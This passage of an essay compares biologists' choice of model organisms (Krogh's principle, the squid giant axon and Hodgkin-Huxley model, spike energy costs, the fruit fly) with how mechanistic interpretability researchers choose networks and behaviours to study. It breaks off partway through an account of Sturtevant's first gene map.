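# What biology's choice of model systems suggests for choosing interpretability targets

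## How biologists choose an organism to study

A model system is an organism, a tissue or an artificial network that researchers study to learn about others. A toxicologist who feeds a chemical to mice, the model system, usually wants to know what it would do to people, the target. Biologists have used model systems for centuries. They pick a species because it breeds fast, survives in the lab or has an organ that is easy to reach, and then they have to decide how much of what they find holds for anything else.

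Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. This work is too slow to do for every behaviour of every network, so a researcher has to choose one network to study and one behaviour to explain. Biologists make a similar choice when they pick an organism. They have been doing so for much longer, and have written a good deal about how they choose.

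Experimental biologists work on a tiny fraction of living species, and they have little alternative because there are so many. In *How to choose your research organism*, Dietrich, Ankeny and colleagues cite a 2011 estimate of 8.7 million species, give or take 1.3 million.

### Krogh's principle

Most discussions of the choice begin with the Danish physiologist August Krogh. In *The Progress of Physiology* (1929), the opening address of an international congress in Boston, he made the famous claim that for a large number of problems "there will be some animal of choice ...", on which a physiologist can study them most conveniently.

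The idea is older than Krogh's statement of it. EPFL's *Krogh's principle*, an online entry from the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, credits the French physiologist Claude Bernard with almost the same words in 1865. Jorgensen (2001), in *August Krogh and Claude Bernard on Basic Principles in Experimental Physiology*, traces the idea through Krogh's teachers and colleagues. The name came later, when the biochemist Hans Krebs wrote about "the August Krogh principle" in 1975. Krebs also made the principle more specific. *What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) reports his observation that a convenient animal is often one of the right size, with its anatomy arranged in a way that suits the process under study.

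*'Extreme' organisms and the problem of generalization* (Green, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways biologists have interpreted the principle. Some take it to mean that an answer found in the best animal for a problem also holds for other species. Green and colleagues treat it as a rule of thumb for finding mechanisms. A biologist looks for an animal in which one mechanism stands out or is easy to study, works out the mechanism there, and only then asks how far it extends. The range of other systems to which a finding applies is called its representational scope, and on this second interpretation it is unknown until someone tests it.

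Krogh's own example was a tortoise. Around 1900, physiologists disagreed about whether the lungs actively secrete oxygen into the blood or the gas diffuses across. In most vertebrates the windpipe divides deep in the body, close to the lungs, but in this tortoise it divides high in the neck, so an experimenter can reach both branches and measure each lung's gas exchange separately. Christian Bohr, Krogh's mentor, had started using the animal in lung research for this reason. Experiments on tortoises and frogs led August and Marie Krogh to conclude in 1910 that the exchange happens "by diffusion and by diffusion alone" (quoted in *August Krogh*, a page on the medical education site LITFL). Physiologists later extended the conclusion to mammals.

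This tortoise was chosen for its unusual windpipe, though nobody would have picked it as a typical vertebrate. The unusual part was where the windpipe forks, which had no obvious bearing on the question under study, how gas crosses a membrane. Much of the argument about convenient animals is about whether the convenient feature is similarly unrelated to the phenomenon being studied in a given case. The biologist Jessica Bolker, whom Green and colleagues quote, takes the principle as a warning because the feature that makes a phenomenon accessible in one animal may also make the phenomenon itself unusual there.

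### What goes wrong without comparison

In 1980, Hans Krebs and John Krebs gave a particularly bad example of biologists generalizing from the animals they studied. In the 1950s and 1960s, ecologists fought over whether the size of an animal population depends on how crowded it already is. Birds and insects live under different constraints, but one camp generalized from birds to all animals and the other did the same from insects. Krebs and Krebs thought the dispute futile and recommended that biologists keep Krogh's principle for questions at the molecular level, where more findings are likely to hold across species.

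Green and colleagues agree about the problem but reject the proposed solution. They think the level of the question matters less than whether anybody compares species, and Krogh's practice supports them. In the same 1929 address, he said that the general problem of excretion would not be solved until physiologists had studied excretory organs "wherever we find them and in all their essential modifications".

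Krogh's work on salt shows how a biologist can find a suitable organism. He wanted to know whether freshwater animals can take up chloride from very dilute water. He and his collaborators tried frogs, crabs and eels, but the results were inconclusive. He then searched the literature and found that a Swedish botanist, Henrik Lundegårdh, had evidence that plant roots absorb and concentrate salts, and that a young Belgian, Henri Koch, had seen signs of something similar in crab gills and in small outgrowths on insect larvae. Krogh invited Koch to his laboratory, and together they demonstrated the mechanism conclusively in the larvae. Krogh based his argument that the mechanism was widespread on a review of studies from across the animal kingdom. He also showed that it runs only when an animal is short of salt, which partly explained the earlier inconclusive results.

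Comparing species can also show that a finding applies only to some of them. People who have starved for a long time, or who have lived on intravenous nutrition, often struggle to restart digestion. Many snakes do it within hours of a meal after months without food, and researchers hoped that the snake's method might suggest a treatment. In birds and mammals, the gut shrinks as cells die and recovers by making new ones, which takes a lot of energy. When researchers studied ball pythons, with mice for comparison, they found that the snake keeps almost all its gut cells and inflates or deflates them by moving droplets of fat. This mechanism seems to be peculiar to snakes and does not generalise to mammals.

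Green and colleagues still considered the python a reasonable choice, because it revealed a mechanism that physiologists had not known about. That defence works for comparative physiology, which studies variation, but it works less well for someone who wanted a result about people. If findings count in favour of the choice whether or not they transfer, the principle does not help anyone choose between two convenient animals.

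### Krogh organisms and standard model organisms

Green and colleagues call an animal a "Krogh organism" if a researcher picks it because one mechanism is unusually easy to see or reach in it. Examples include the tortoise and the squid, which is chosen for its giant nerve fibre. Krebs used pigeon breast muscle to work out much of the citric acid cycle, a central pathway by which cells extract energy from food. He thought the muscle was useful because its mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing bodies) are sturdy enough to withstand both the hard work of flight and mincing in the lab.

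Standard model organisms, such as the fruit fly, the mouse and the worm *C. elegans*, are species that large communities of researchers keep, standardise, share and use to study many questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list in 2000, which had grown to thirteen species by 2007. Ankeny and Leonelli argue that these species form a distinct category, because researchers expect results from them to apply widely and combine findings from different disciplines to understand the whole organism. Inbred strains, stock centres and databases make this possible. A Krogh organism, which researchers use to answer a single question, typically has none of these resources.

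A species can be excellent in one role and poor in the other. *C. elegans* is among the best-supported animals in biology, yet the physiologist Kevin Strange, quoted by Dietrich and colleagues, observed that it "violates Krogh's Principle when it comes to electrophysiology". Most of its cells are very small, and its tough, pressurised skin keeps electrodes out. Roles also change over time. In *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms*, Martín-Villuendas (2026) points out that a species may begin as a solution to one researcher's problem and become a standard organism once techniques, stocks and a community develop around it. A standard organism can also serve as a Krogh organism when one of its peculiarities suits a particular question.

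Standardisation also has drawbacks. Breeding out variation makes experiments easier to repeat, but it can make the animal less like what it is meant to represent. Some biomedical researchers now deliberately re-expose laboratory mice to microbes, arguing that animals from over-controlled conditions are a worse guide to patients. A popular species also attracts more work simply because it is popular. Rats and mice made up about 90 percent of the mammals in physiology research in 2009, up from 18 percent when Krogh gave his address, according to a review that Green and colleagues cite.

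Cancer research illustrates what such a narrow range can miss. Mice and rats often develop tumours and live short lives, which makes them useful for testing carcinogens and treatments but poorly suited to the search for natural defences against cancer. The naked mole rat, a long-lived rodent that rarely develops cancer, is better suited to that search. Its cells stop dividing at much lower densities than mouse or human cells do. They also secrete a form of hyaluronan, a component of the material between cells, with molecules more than five times as large as those of mouse or human hyaluronan. Physiologists call such an animal a negative model because they choose it for lacking the condition they are studying. When Green and colleagues wrote, it was too early to tell whether any treatment would follow.

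Bolker also distinguished exemplars from surrogates. An exemplar is an instance of a general class, as zebrafish are when developmental biologists watch their embryos to learn how vertebrates develop. A surrogate replaces one particular target, as a rat does when a drug company wants to know about human patients. Biologists need different evidence to justify each. An exemplar may be an unusual member of its class, so Bolker advises biologists to avoid highly specialised species and to prefer those that keep the ancestral or most common form of the trait. A surrogate need not be typical, but it has to respond to an experimental manipulation as the target would, at least in the process under study.

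Bolker's advice on exemplars is in tension with Krogh's, since Krogh organisms are often useful because they are extreme. One way to reconcile the two is to study both ends of a range. Australian hopping mice live in deserts and produce very concentrated urine. Their loops of Henle, a part of the kidney that recovers water, are extraordinarily long, while those of aquatic freshwater mammals are exceptionally short. Neither group is typical, but comparing them makes it easier to see what the loop does in all other mammals.

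### Twenty criteria

Biologists can mean many things by "convenience", and Dietrich and colleagues tried to find out what they are. They first catalogued how biologists interpreted Krogh's principle in more than 160 articles found through a citation search. They then added to the list from historical scholarship, unpublished protocols shared between laboratories, and their own observations and interviews in laboratories in Europe, the United States and Australia over about twenty years. The final list has twenty criteria, grouped under five headings.

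| Head | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Access | ease of supply; access to the phenomenon; ethical considerations |
| Tractability | standardisation; viability and durability; responsiveness to experiment; available methods; risks to the researcher |
| Resourcing | previous use; fit with existing theory; training required; databases and other information |
| Economies | institutional support; cost; community support; emotional and cultural attachment |
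| Promise | commercial and other applications; potential for comparison; potential for medical use; novelty |

Some criteria are hard limits. Ethical rules exclude many experiments on primates, whatever their scientific merits. Other criteria, such as cost, only make a species more or less attractive. At the University of Michigan, housing a mouse cost $0.44 a day and housing a pig cost $17.42. Criteria can also reinforce one another, as when a long history of use produces good databases and the databases attract more users. But they can conflict, because a heavily studied species is less likely to yield a surprise, so some biologists look for an animal that raises new questions (the "inverse Krogh principle").

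The ecologist Richard Levins argued in the 1960s that no mathematical model of a population can be fully general, realistic and precise at once. Dietrich and colleagues asked whether choosing an organism involves similar trade-offs and concluded that there are no fixed ones. Which criteria conflict depends on the project, and researchers can often avoid a conflict by changing the question. For example, before submersibles existed, a biologist who could not study how fish hunt in the deep ocean could study how they hunt in a lake instead.

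Few of the twenty criteria concern the target. Potential for comparison and potential for medical use bear directly on whether a finding will apply beyond the organism studied, but most of the others concern laboratory work. A biologist could choose a species that meets nearly all the criteria but resembles no other species. An acknowledged weakness of the list is that biologists rarely publish their reasons for choosing an organism, and those who do may give neater reasons than they had at the time. Researchers who work on thale cress, the standard plant of genetics, have called its original selection "fortunate" because several of its advantages were discovered only later.

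### The extrapolator's circle

*Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, by Levy and Currie, describes three ways biologists justify carrying a result from one species to another. The most direct is to look for the same thing in the target species, as molecular geneticists do when they search one genome for a sequence they found in another. This is safe, but the first organism then serves only as a hint about where to look. The second way relies on circumstantial evidence. If many species already resemble one another in some broad respect, a detailed finding in one of them probably holds in the rest, which is how Hodgkin and Huxley generalized from the squid axon. The third way relies on shared ancestry. Related species have probably kept what their common ancestor had, and the more basic the mechanism, the safer this inference is. Levy and Currie regard inference from ancestry as close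 to unique to biology.

The last two routes face a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Suppose a pharmacologist wants to know whether a drug that is safe in rats is also safe in people. Rats are a good guide only if they resemble people in the ways that matter to this drug. But to establish that, the pharmacologist seems to need to know already how the drug acts in people, which would make the rat study unnecessary.

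In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Steel replies that the comparison can be partial. The researcher first works out the mechanism in the model system, then compares it with the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ and where a difference would change the outcome. Late steps are especially informative because an important difference early in the chain should also affect later steps. Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that grow on grain and nuts. It causes liver cancer readily in rats but much less readily in mice, so results from the two animals support different conclusions about people. The liver turns the toxin into a compound that damages DNA, and other enzymes make that compound harmless. Toxicologists could compare these steps in liver tissue from all three species without causing cancer in people. At the steps where rats and mice differ,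 people were more like rats.

The python fits the same pattern, with the opposite result. Researchers needed to know only that mammals, unlike the python, rebuild the gut with new cells. They did not need a full account of how the human gut recovers from starvation.

Steel's procedure breaks the circle only if researchers already have a fair idea of where differences are likely to lie, which usually comes from earlier comparisons of many species. They will miss a difference at a step they didn't check unless its effects show up at one they did. And if the checks in the target become thorough enough, the model system has little left to contribute. The approach is worthwhile when checking for a mechanism takes much less work than finding it.

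### Networks in the same terms

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. To train a language network, a program repeatedly feeds in text, measures how badly the network predicts what comes next, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weights normally stay fixed after training. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from a particular input, so they change with every sentence.

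Most language networks are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. One part of a layer consists of attention heads. At each position, a head assigns shares that add up to one across that token and every earlier one, and uses these shares to mix information from those positions into the current one. The other part of the layer works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

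A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, after "the keys to the cabinet", a competent network gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. If an attention head in a middle layer carried the information that "keys" is plural to the last position, and a later component used it to raise the probability of "are", those two components would form a small circuit.

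To test such a claim, researchers use an intervention, changing or removing an internal component or activation to see what happens. Here they might replace the head's activation with the one it produces for "the key to the cabinet". If the network now gives "is" the higher probability, the head's output affected the prediction. If nothing changes, the head may carry information the network never uses, or another component may be doing the same job.

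In interpretability, the network corresponds to the organism, the behaviour to the trait, and an intervention to cutting a nerve or disabling a gene. A very small network in which a researcher can follow one mechanism from end to end resembles a Krogh organism. A network that many groups study with common tools would resemble a standard model organism, and some researchers have called for such a "Drosophila" of interpretability. Bolker's distinction between exemplars and surrogates also applies. A researcher who studies a small transformer to learn about transformers in general is using it as an exemplar and needs evidence that it is typical. If the goal is instead to predict what a particular commercial network will do, the small transformer is a surrogate, and the researcher needs evidence that the two networks respond alike to the same interventions.

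Philosophers have already applied these categories to the neural networks that cognitive scientists sometimes use as stand-ins for animals or people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by M. Hardalupas that such networks are best classed as Krogh organisms. They suit particular problems, but they share no evolutionary history with animals, so there is no principled way to decide which animals the results should apply to. In interpretability, the target is another network, often one with the same basic design, so researchers have a stronger basis for deciding where their results apply.

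The behaviour researchers want to study limits which networks they can use. Dietrich and colleagues remark that a biologist who wants to study predation in fish needs a species that hunts. Similarly, researchers cannot learn how larger networks do arithmetic by studying one too small to do it, however easy that network is to analyse.

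## The squid giant axon

The squid giant axon is probably the best-known success of Krogh's principle. An axon is the long fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals. Each signal is an action potential, or spike, a brief jump in the voltage across the fibre's membrane. Between 1939 and 1952, physiologists worked out how the spike arises, using an axon wide enough to put electrodes inside. Much of what they found holds for other animals, including people, but some of it does not, and one number from the squid distorted estimates of how the mammalian brain uses energy.

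### How the axon came into physiology

The American anatomist L. W. Williams described the squid's very large nerve fibres in 1909. Carmeliet (2019), in *From Bernstein's rheotome to Neher‐Sakmann’s patch electrode. The action potential*, quotes Williams's guess that everyone had missed them because it was nearly impossible to believe that something so large could be a nerve fibre. Physiologists overlooked Williams's work for about 25 years. Then the British zoologist J. Z. Young came across the same structures while studying squid and their relatives, and published on them in 1936.

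Young spent that summer at the marine laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, trying to prove that the transparent tubes were axons. According to Keynes, in *J Z and the discovery of squid giant nerve fibres*, he and several colleagues tried to record spikes from single fibres and failed. He and Keffer Hartline then put sodium citrate on one end of a fibre and picked up a rhythmic discharge at the other, which proved that the tubes were axons. Young later showed that the fibres make the muscles of the squid's body wall contract all at once, which forces out a jet of water and shoots the animal away from danger. Wide axons conduct faster than narrow ones, which helps the squid escape quickly.

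He also recruited the physiologists who would use the axon. One was Kenneth Cole of Columbia University, who had once lodged with Williams's widow and had already read the forgotten monograph. Another was Alan Hodgkin of Cambridge, who learned from Cole how to dissect the axon.

The axon's diameter mattered because the electrodes of the time, which researchers pulled by hand, were too large to enter an ordinary cell without wrecking it (*The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, 2024). The squid's axon is between half a millimetre and a millimetre across, whereas, according to *Model organisms and systems in neuroethology*, the widest axons in mammals are less than a tenth of a millimetre across. In the summer of 1939, Hodgkin and his student Andrew Huxley, working in Plymouth, pushed a glass tube a tenth of a millimetre wide down the inside of a squid axon.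 Cole and Howard Curtis did much the same at Woods Hole.

Both pairs were surprised to find that the voltage inside the squid axon went well past zero during a spike. This contradicted the standard theory, which the German physiologist Julius Bernstein had published in 1902. Bernstein thought that a resting membrane lets only potassium through. Potassium is concentrated inside the cell, so some leaks out and leaves the inside negative. During a spike, he thought, the membrane briefly lets every ion through and the voltage collapses to about zero. Hodgkin and Katz (1949), in *The effect of sodium ions on the electrical activity*, put the resting voltage at about −50 millivolts (mV) and the height of the spike at about 100 mV, so the inside must become positive at the peak.

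After the war, Hodgkin proposed that the membrane briefly becomes permeable to sodium, which is concentrated outside the cell and would carry positive charge in. He and Bernard Katz tested the idea in 1947 by changing the sodium in the seawater around the axon. The height of the spike changed roughly as the theory required, and an axon with no sodium around it could not fire. Work on frogs had already provided a strong hint. In 1902 Ernest Overton found that frog muscle and nerve stop responding to electrical stimulation in a sugar solution without sodium or lithium, and he suggested that sodium enters as potassium leaves.

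### The voltage clamp

By then physiologists had a good idea which ions were involved, but they could not measure the flow of each ion separately. During a spike, the voltage changes how easily ions cross the membrane, and the ions that cross change the voltage, so a recording of an ordinary spike mixes the two effects. The voltage clamp separates them by holding the voltage constant. Cole was the first to clamp the giant axon, and Hodgkin and Huxley then used the method to make the measurements behind *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction* (1952).

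1. The experimenter threads a long electrode with two fine wires down the inside of the axon. One wire measures the voltage and the other delivers current. Because the wires run along the fibre, the whole stretch of membrane has the same voltage and no spike can travel along it.
2. The experimenter chooses a new voltage. An amplifier compares it with the measured voltage and delivers whatever current removes the difference.
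3. A brief surge of current charges the membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does. Once the voltage is steady the surge is over, and any current that still crosses the membrane consists of moving ions.
4. Those ions would shift the voltage, so the amplifier has to supply an equal current to cancel their effect. A record of its output is therefore a record of the ionic current.
5. The experimenter repeats the procedure at many other voltages.

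When Hodgkin and Huxley depolarised the axon (made its inside less negative), current flowed inward briefly and then outward for as long as they held the voltage. To test whether sodium carried the early current, they replaced the sodium in the seawater with choline, a positive ion that does not cross the membrane in sodium's place and leaves the resting voltage unchanged. The inward current disappeared and the late outward current remained.

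They could then separate the two currents by subtraction. They assumed that the potassium current is the same in seawater and in a low-sodium solution, and that the sodium current has the same time course in both but is smaller in the low-sodium solution by a factor k. The total is I_Na + I_K in seawater and k·I_Na + I_K in the low-sodium solution. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − k)·I_Na, and the early part of the two records gives k. Dividing each current by the force driving its ion gives a conductance, a measure of how easily the ion crosses.

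After a depolarisation, the sodium conductance rose quickly and then fell again, even though the voltage stayed at its new level. The potassium conductance rose more slowly and stayed up. Hodgkin and Huxley could also tell that the voltage, not the current, controls these changes, because the sodium current followed the same time course even when they lowered the outside sodium enough to reverse the current's direction.

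### The membrane equation

The 1952 paper combines these results in one equation for the voltage across a small patch of membrane. In modern notation it is:

C dV/dt = I − gNa m³h(V − ENa) − gK n⁴(V − EK) − gL(V − EL)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V, t | voltage of the inside relative to the outside; time |
| C | capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by one volt, about 1 microfarad per cm² of membrane |
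| dV/dt | how fast the voltage is changing |
| I | current supplied from outside the patch, by an electrode or by a neighbouring stretch of axon |
| gNa, gK | the largest conductance the membrane can have for sodium and for potassium |
| gL | a small, constant conductance for everything else that leaks across |
| ENa, EK, EL | the voltage at which the net flow of sodium, of potassium or of the leak stops |
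| m, n | how far the sodium and potassium conductances are switched on, from 0 to 1 |
| h | how much of the sodium conductance is available, from 0 (all blocked) to 1 (none blocked) |

Each of the last three terms is a conductance multiplied by the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which that flow would stop. Together with I, they give the net current that charges the membrane. The quantities m, h and n change over time according to equations of the same form. For n, the equation is dn/dt = αn(1 − n) − βn·n, where αn and βn are rates that depend only on the voltage. One can picture n as the proportion of particles in the membrane that are in a certain position, which they enter at rate αn and leave at rate βn.

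Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power to match the shape of their recordings. After a depolarisation the potassium conductance rises with a delay, but it falls at once when the voltage returns to rest. While n itself has no delay in either direction, n⁴ rises with a delay and falls without one, as if four particles had to be in position before potassium could cross. A fifth or sixth power would have fitted slightly better, but they did not think the improvement worth the extra complication. For sodium they used m³ and multiplied it by h to account for the later fall in conductance.

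With the membrane at rest, the 1952 rates give m ≈ 0.05, h ≈ 0.6 and n ≈ 0.32. The sodium conductance is then less than a ten-thousandth of its maximum and the potassium conductance about a hundredth, so the voltage stays near EK. When a brief shock depolarises the membrane by 15 mV, m responds fastest, so sodium conductance rises, sodium enters and V increases, which raises m further. This feedback drives the voltage up towards ENa, producing a spike. A much smaller shock fails to produce one because the outward currents return the voltage to rest before the feedback can build up. The calculated threshold was about 6 mV, compared with about 8 mV in a real axon.

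The slower variables, h and n, end the spike. At 50 mV above rest, m approaches its new value with a time constant of about 0.3 milliseconds, compared with about 1.1 for h and about 2.1 for n. So h falls and shuts off the sodium current while n is still rising, and potassium then flows out and brings the voltage down. Since n also takes time to fall, the voltage dips below its resting level for several milliseconds. During the dip, h is still low and n is still high, so a second shock soon after the first produces little or no response.

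Hodgkin and Huxley tested the equation against measurements they had not used to build it. They set all its constants from clamp records, in which the voltage is fixed and no spike can occur, and then calculated the spike by hand. For a spike that travels along the axon, they had to guess the speed. A wrong guess sent the calculated voltage towards plus or minus infinity, and only the right speed brought it back to rest. For one axon, the calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second and the measured speed was 21.2. The calculated rise in total conductance during the spike also agreed well with what Cole and Curtis had measured in 1938 with electrodes outside the axon.

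The calculated spikes had peaks that were too sharp, and the equations predicted that more potassium would cross the membrane in each direction than experiments on cuttlefish axons indicated. Hodgkin and Huxley had no good explanation for the potassium discrepancy. They also said that quite different equations would probably have fitted the data as well, so the success of their equations was not evidence for the moving particles.

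### What carried over to other cells

Brown (2022), in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, calls the impact of Hodgkin and Huxley's work universal because it applies broadly to all excitable cells. Hodgkin and Huxley made a narrower claim, writing that their equations apply in their present form "only to the isolated squid giant axon". They knew that changing the sodium and potassium outside a cell has similar effects in many excitable tissues, and took this as a sign that the basic mechanism might be shared. But the spikes of those tissues differ greatly in shape, so at least some of the numbers in the equations had to differ too.

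The basic mechanism turned out to be widespread. Nerve and muscle cells in many animals have sodium and potassium conductances that depend on voltage, and biologists now know which proteins are responsible. Hodgkin and Huxley did not, and *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (2025) points out that their 1952 papers never mention ion channels. But they found that a depolarisation of 4 mV could multiply the sodium conductance by e, or about 2.7. If the conductance were controlled by a single electronic charge moving across the membrane, the same increase would take about 25 mV. They concluded that whatever controls the conductance must behave as if it carries about six charges, and that its movement should produce a small current of its own.

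They found no sign of such a current, which would have been tiny compared with the flow of sodium. Researchers at Woods Hole and at Plymouth recorded it in squid axons in 1974. Ten years later, as Keynes recounts, Shosaku Numa's group in Kyoto sequenced the gene for the electric eel's sodium channel, and related channels from many other animals were soon sequenced too. Biologists could then justify the generalisation by shared ancestry and by looking for the same proteins in other species, whereas in 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley had only a resemblance between tissues.

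The form of the equations also carried over to other cells. CellML's *Hodgkin, Huxley, 1952*, an entry in an online library of biological equations, describes it as the basis for almost all later descriptions of ionic currents in excitable tissue, including heart muscle. Researchers keep the sum of currents, each with its own conductance and switching variables, and replace the squid's numbers with measurements from the cell they study. They may also add currents that were not needed for the squid axon.

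The voltage clamp at first needed a cell large enough for the electrodes. In 1976, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann introduced the patch electrode, a fine glass pipette that seals onto the surface of a cell. Carmeliet describes how one version of it made voltage clamping possible in small cells. Keynes remarks that few people who now study ion channels have ever seen a squid.

### A current the squid axon does not need

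Many nerve cells signal the strength of an input by how often they fire, and a weak, steady input may produce only a few spikes a second. In the squid equations, by contrast, increasing the steady current takes the axon from silence straight to rapid firing, and the rate then varies over only a narrow range. Hodgkin had already found in 1948 that some crab axons can fire slowly while others start at a high rate, which gave reason to doubt that the squid's behaviour was general.

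John Connor and Charles Stevens found one explanation in the cell bodies of sea slug neurons, which are also large enough to clamp. Their *Prediction of repetitive firing behaviour from voltage clamp data on an isolated neurone soma* (1971) adds another potassium current, called the A-type current, to the squid's two main currents. It switches on at voltages below the threshold for a spike, then switches off even if the voltage stays the same.

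At the cell's usual resting voltage, most of the A-type conductance is blocked. The dip in voltage after a spike removes the block. When a steady input then pushes the voltage back towards threshold, the A-type current switches on and carries potassium out, which cancels much of the input. The voltage climbs slowly until the current has switched itself off, and the cell then fires again, much later than it would have without the current.

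Connor and Stevens found the A-type current with the voltage clamp. They described it by adding one term of the Hodgkin–Huxley kind, with one variable that switches the conductance on and another that blocks it. So the method and the form of the equations worked in the slug, even though the list of currents from the squid was incomplete. Further work on the squid axon would not have shown how the slug's neurons fire slowly, so someone had to clamp a slow-firing cell to find out.

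### What a spike costs

A spike uses energy because the cell must afterwards pump out the sodium that entered. Raising the voltage of a membrane with a capacitance of 1 microfarad per cm² by 100 mV takes 10⁻⁷ coulombs of charge per cm². A mole of sodium ions carries about 96,485 coulombs, so the minimum sodium entry is about 1.04 × 10⁻¹² moles, or 1.04 picomoles, per cm². The pump uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, for every three sodium ions it removes, so removing this minimum takes about 0.35 picomoles of ATP per cm².

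Real spikes use more energy than the minimum. Moujahid and d'Anjou (2012), in *Metabolic efficiency with fast spiking in the squid axon*, explain that many of the squid's sodium channels are still open while the voltage is falling, so sodium keeps coming in as potassium goes out. The two flows cancel electrically, so the extra sodium doesn't change the voltage, but the cell still has to pump it out. Hodgkin (1951), in *The ionic basis of electrical activity in nerve and muscle*, gave about 3 picomoles of sodium per cm² for one spike, roughly three times the minimum. Later calculations with the squid equations gave about four times the minimum.

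David Attwell and Simon Laughlin used the factor of four in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). To work out how rodent grey matter divides its energy between different kinds of signalling, they estimated how many ions cross the membranes in each and converted the totals to ATP. For spikes, they calculated the minimum sodium entry and multiplied it by four. They estimated that spikes use 47 percent of the energy spent on signalling, the largest share.

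In *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009) measured the currents in thin axons in the rat hippocampus. The sodium current dies away quickly and the potassium current starts late, so the two overlap very little. Sodium entry was only about 1.3 times the minimum.

If spikes use 1.3 times the minimum energy instead of 4 times, and everything else stays the same, their part of the energy budget falls from 47 of 100 units to about 15 of 68, or about 22 percent. The revised budget for the cerebral cortex that Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell published in 2012 gives 21 percent. In that budget, half of the signalling energy goes to the receiving side of synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to another.

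Temperature complicates the comparison of energy efficiency between squid and mammalian axons. Yu, Hill and McCormick (2012), in *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials*, note that Hodgkin's squid simulations assumed 18°C while the mammalian recordings were made at 37°C. When they raised the temperature in the squid equations, the excess sodium entry fell sharply, and it also fell in equations for a mammalian axon. The factor of four therefore partly reflects the lower temperature in the squid simulations, as well as the species.

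Applying a factor of 1.3 to every mammalian neuron could be wrong for the same reason as applying the squid's factor of four. Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010), in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*, simulated spikes in several kinds of cell and calculated the charge that the overlap wastes. This wasted charge ranged from 9 nanocoulombs per cm² in a rat granule cell to 1,034 in the squid axon at 6.3°C, while the 100 mV change in voltage itself needs 100. Because the range is so wide, an energy budget for a particular brain region needs measurements from the cells in that region.

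### Choosing an animal for one part

The axon's width made it convenient to study but had little to do with how voltage controls sodium and potassium. The forked windpipe of Krogh's tortoise was convenient in the same way. The finding about conductances carried over well. Firing patterns and energy use, however, depend on what an axon is for. A squid uses its giant axons to escape, so they have no obvious need to turn a weak input into slow firing, and an axon that fires mainly in emergencies may lose little by wasting sodium. This explanation is plausible, but the energy measurements don't test it directly.

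Hodgkin and Huxley warned in their 1952 paper that they expected the numbers in their equations to differ between tissues. This warning would have applied to the energy budget, because those numbers determine how fast h falls and n rises, and so how much the two currents overlap. Attwell and Laughlin had little choice but to rely on the squid axon in 2001, since nobody had yet made the measurement in thin mammalian axons. Alle and colleagues could make it because they chose axons with unusually large terminals, which could take a patch electrode. They too had picked a cell for its convenience, but it came from the kind of brain the budget was about.

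## The fruit fly, and chess as the "Drosophila" of artificial intelligence

Physiologists used the squid to study one mechanism, but geneticists have used the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* for more than a century to study questions ranging from how chromosomes carry genes to how animals keep time. Some of their findings hold for people, while others don't hold even for most insects. In the 1960s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began to call chess the Drosophila of their field. They hoped to learn about intelligence in general from a small, convenient problem, but some later complained that they had mostly learned how to win at chess.

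### How a teaching animal became a research tool

The fruit fly suits the study of heredity because it can complete its life cycle in ten days and have up to a thousand offspring. Kohler (1999), in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, agrees that these were real advantages but argues that the American zoologist Thomas Hunt Morgan discovered them by accident. Students often learn instead that he brought the fly into his laboratory at Columbia University because of them. Biologists had kept flies for about a decade, mainly for student projects. Flies were plentiful in orchards in the autumn, stayed active through the winter and cost almost nothing to replace when a beginner killed a culture. For the same reason, few biologists took them seriously as research animals.

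Morgan was using flies to test the idea that a wild species under intense selection enters a "mutating period" in which it varies far more than usual. In January 1910, after about two years, he complained to a colleague that he had found nothing. Over the next few months he began to notice flies that differed sharply from the rest, including a male with white eyes instead of red. Among its grandchildren, white eyes appeared in the proportions that Mendel's rules of heredity predict, but only in males. Morgan concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that the factor for eye colour is on the chromosome that determines sex.

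Visible mutations turn up in only a few flies per hundred thousand, so a biologist has to breed and inspect enormous numbers to find them. Some of Morgan's experiments required more than 100,000 flies. William Castle at Harvard probably bred enough flies to find mutants too, but he only wanted to know whether inbreeding makes flies less fertile. To save time, he counted pupae and did not inspect large numbers of adults, so he missed the mutants. Morgan himself had earlier dismissed some mutants as extreme cases of normal variation, and recognised them only after he had seen a few striking ones.

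### From counts to a map

A gene is a stretch of a chromosome, and flies carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent. When a female makes eggs, the two chromosomes of a pair can swap matching segments, which geneticists call crossing over. Morgan suggested that genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, and that the farther apart two of them lie, the more often crossing over separates them.

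His student Alfred Sturtevant, still an undergraduate, saw that this could be used to make a map. Sturtevant (1913), in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila*, worked out the relative positions of six genes on one chromosome. According to the biographical memoir *Alfred Henry Sturtevant*, he proposed 1 percent of crossing over as the unit of distance.

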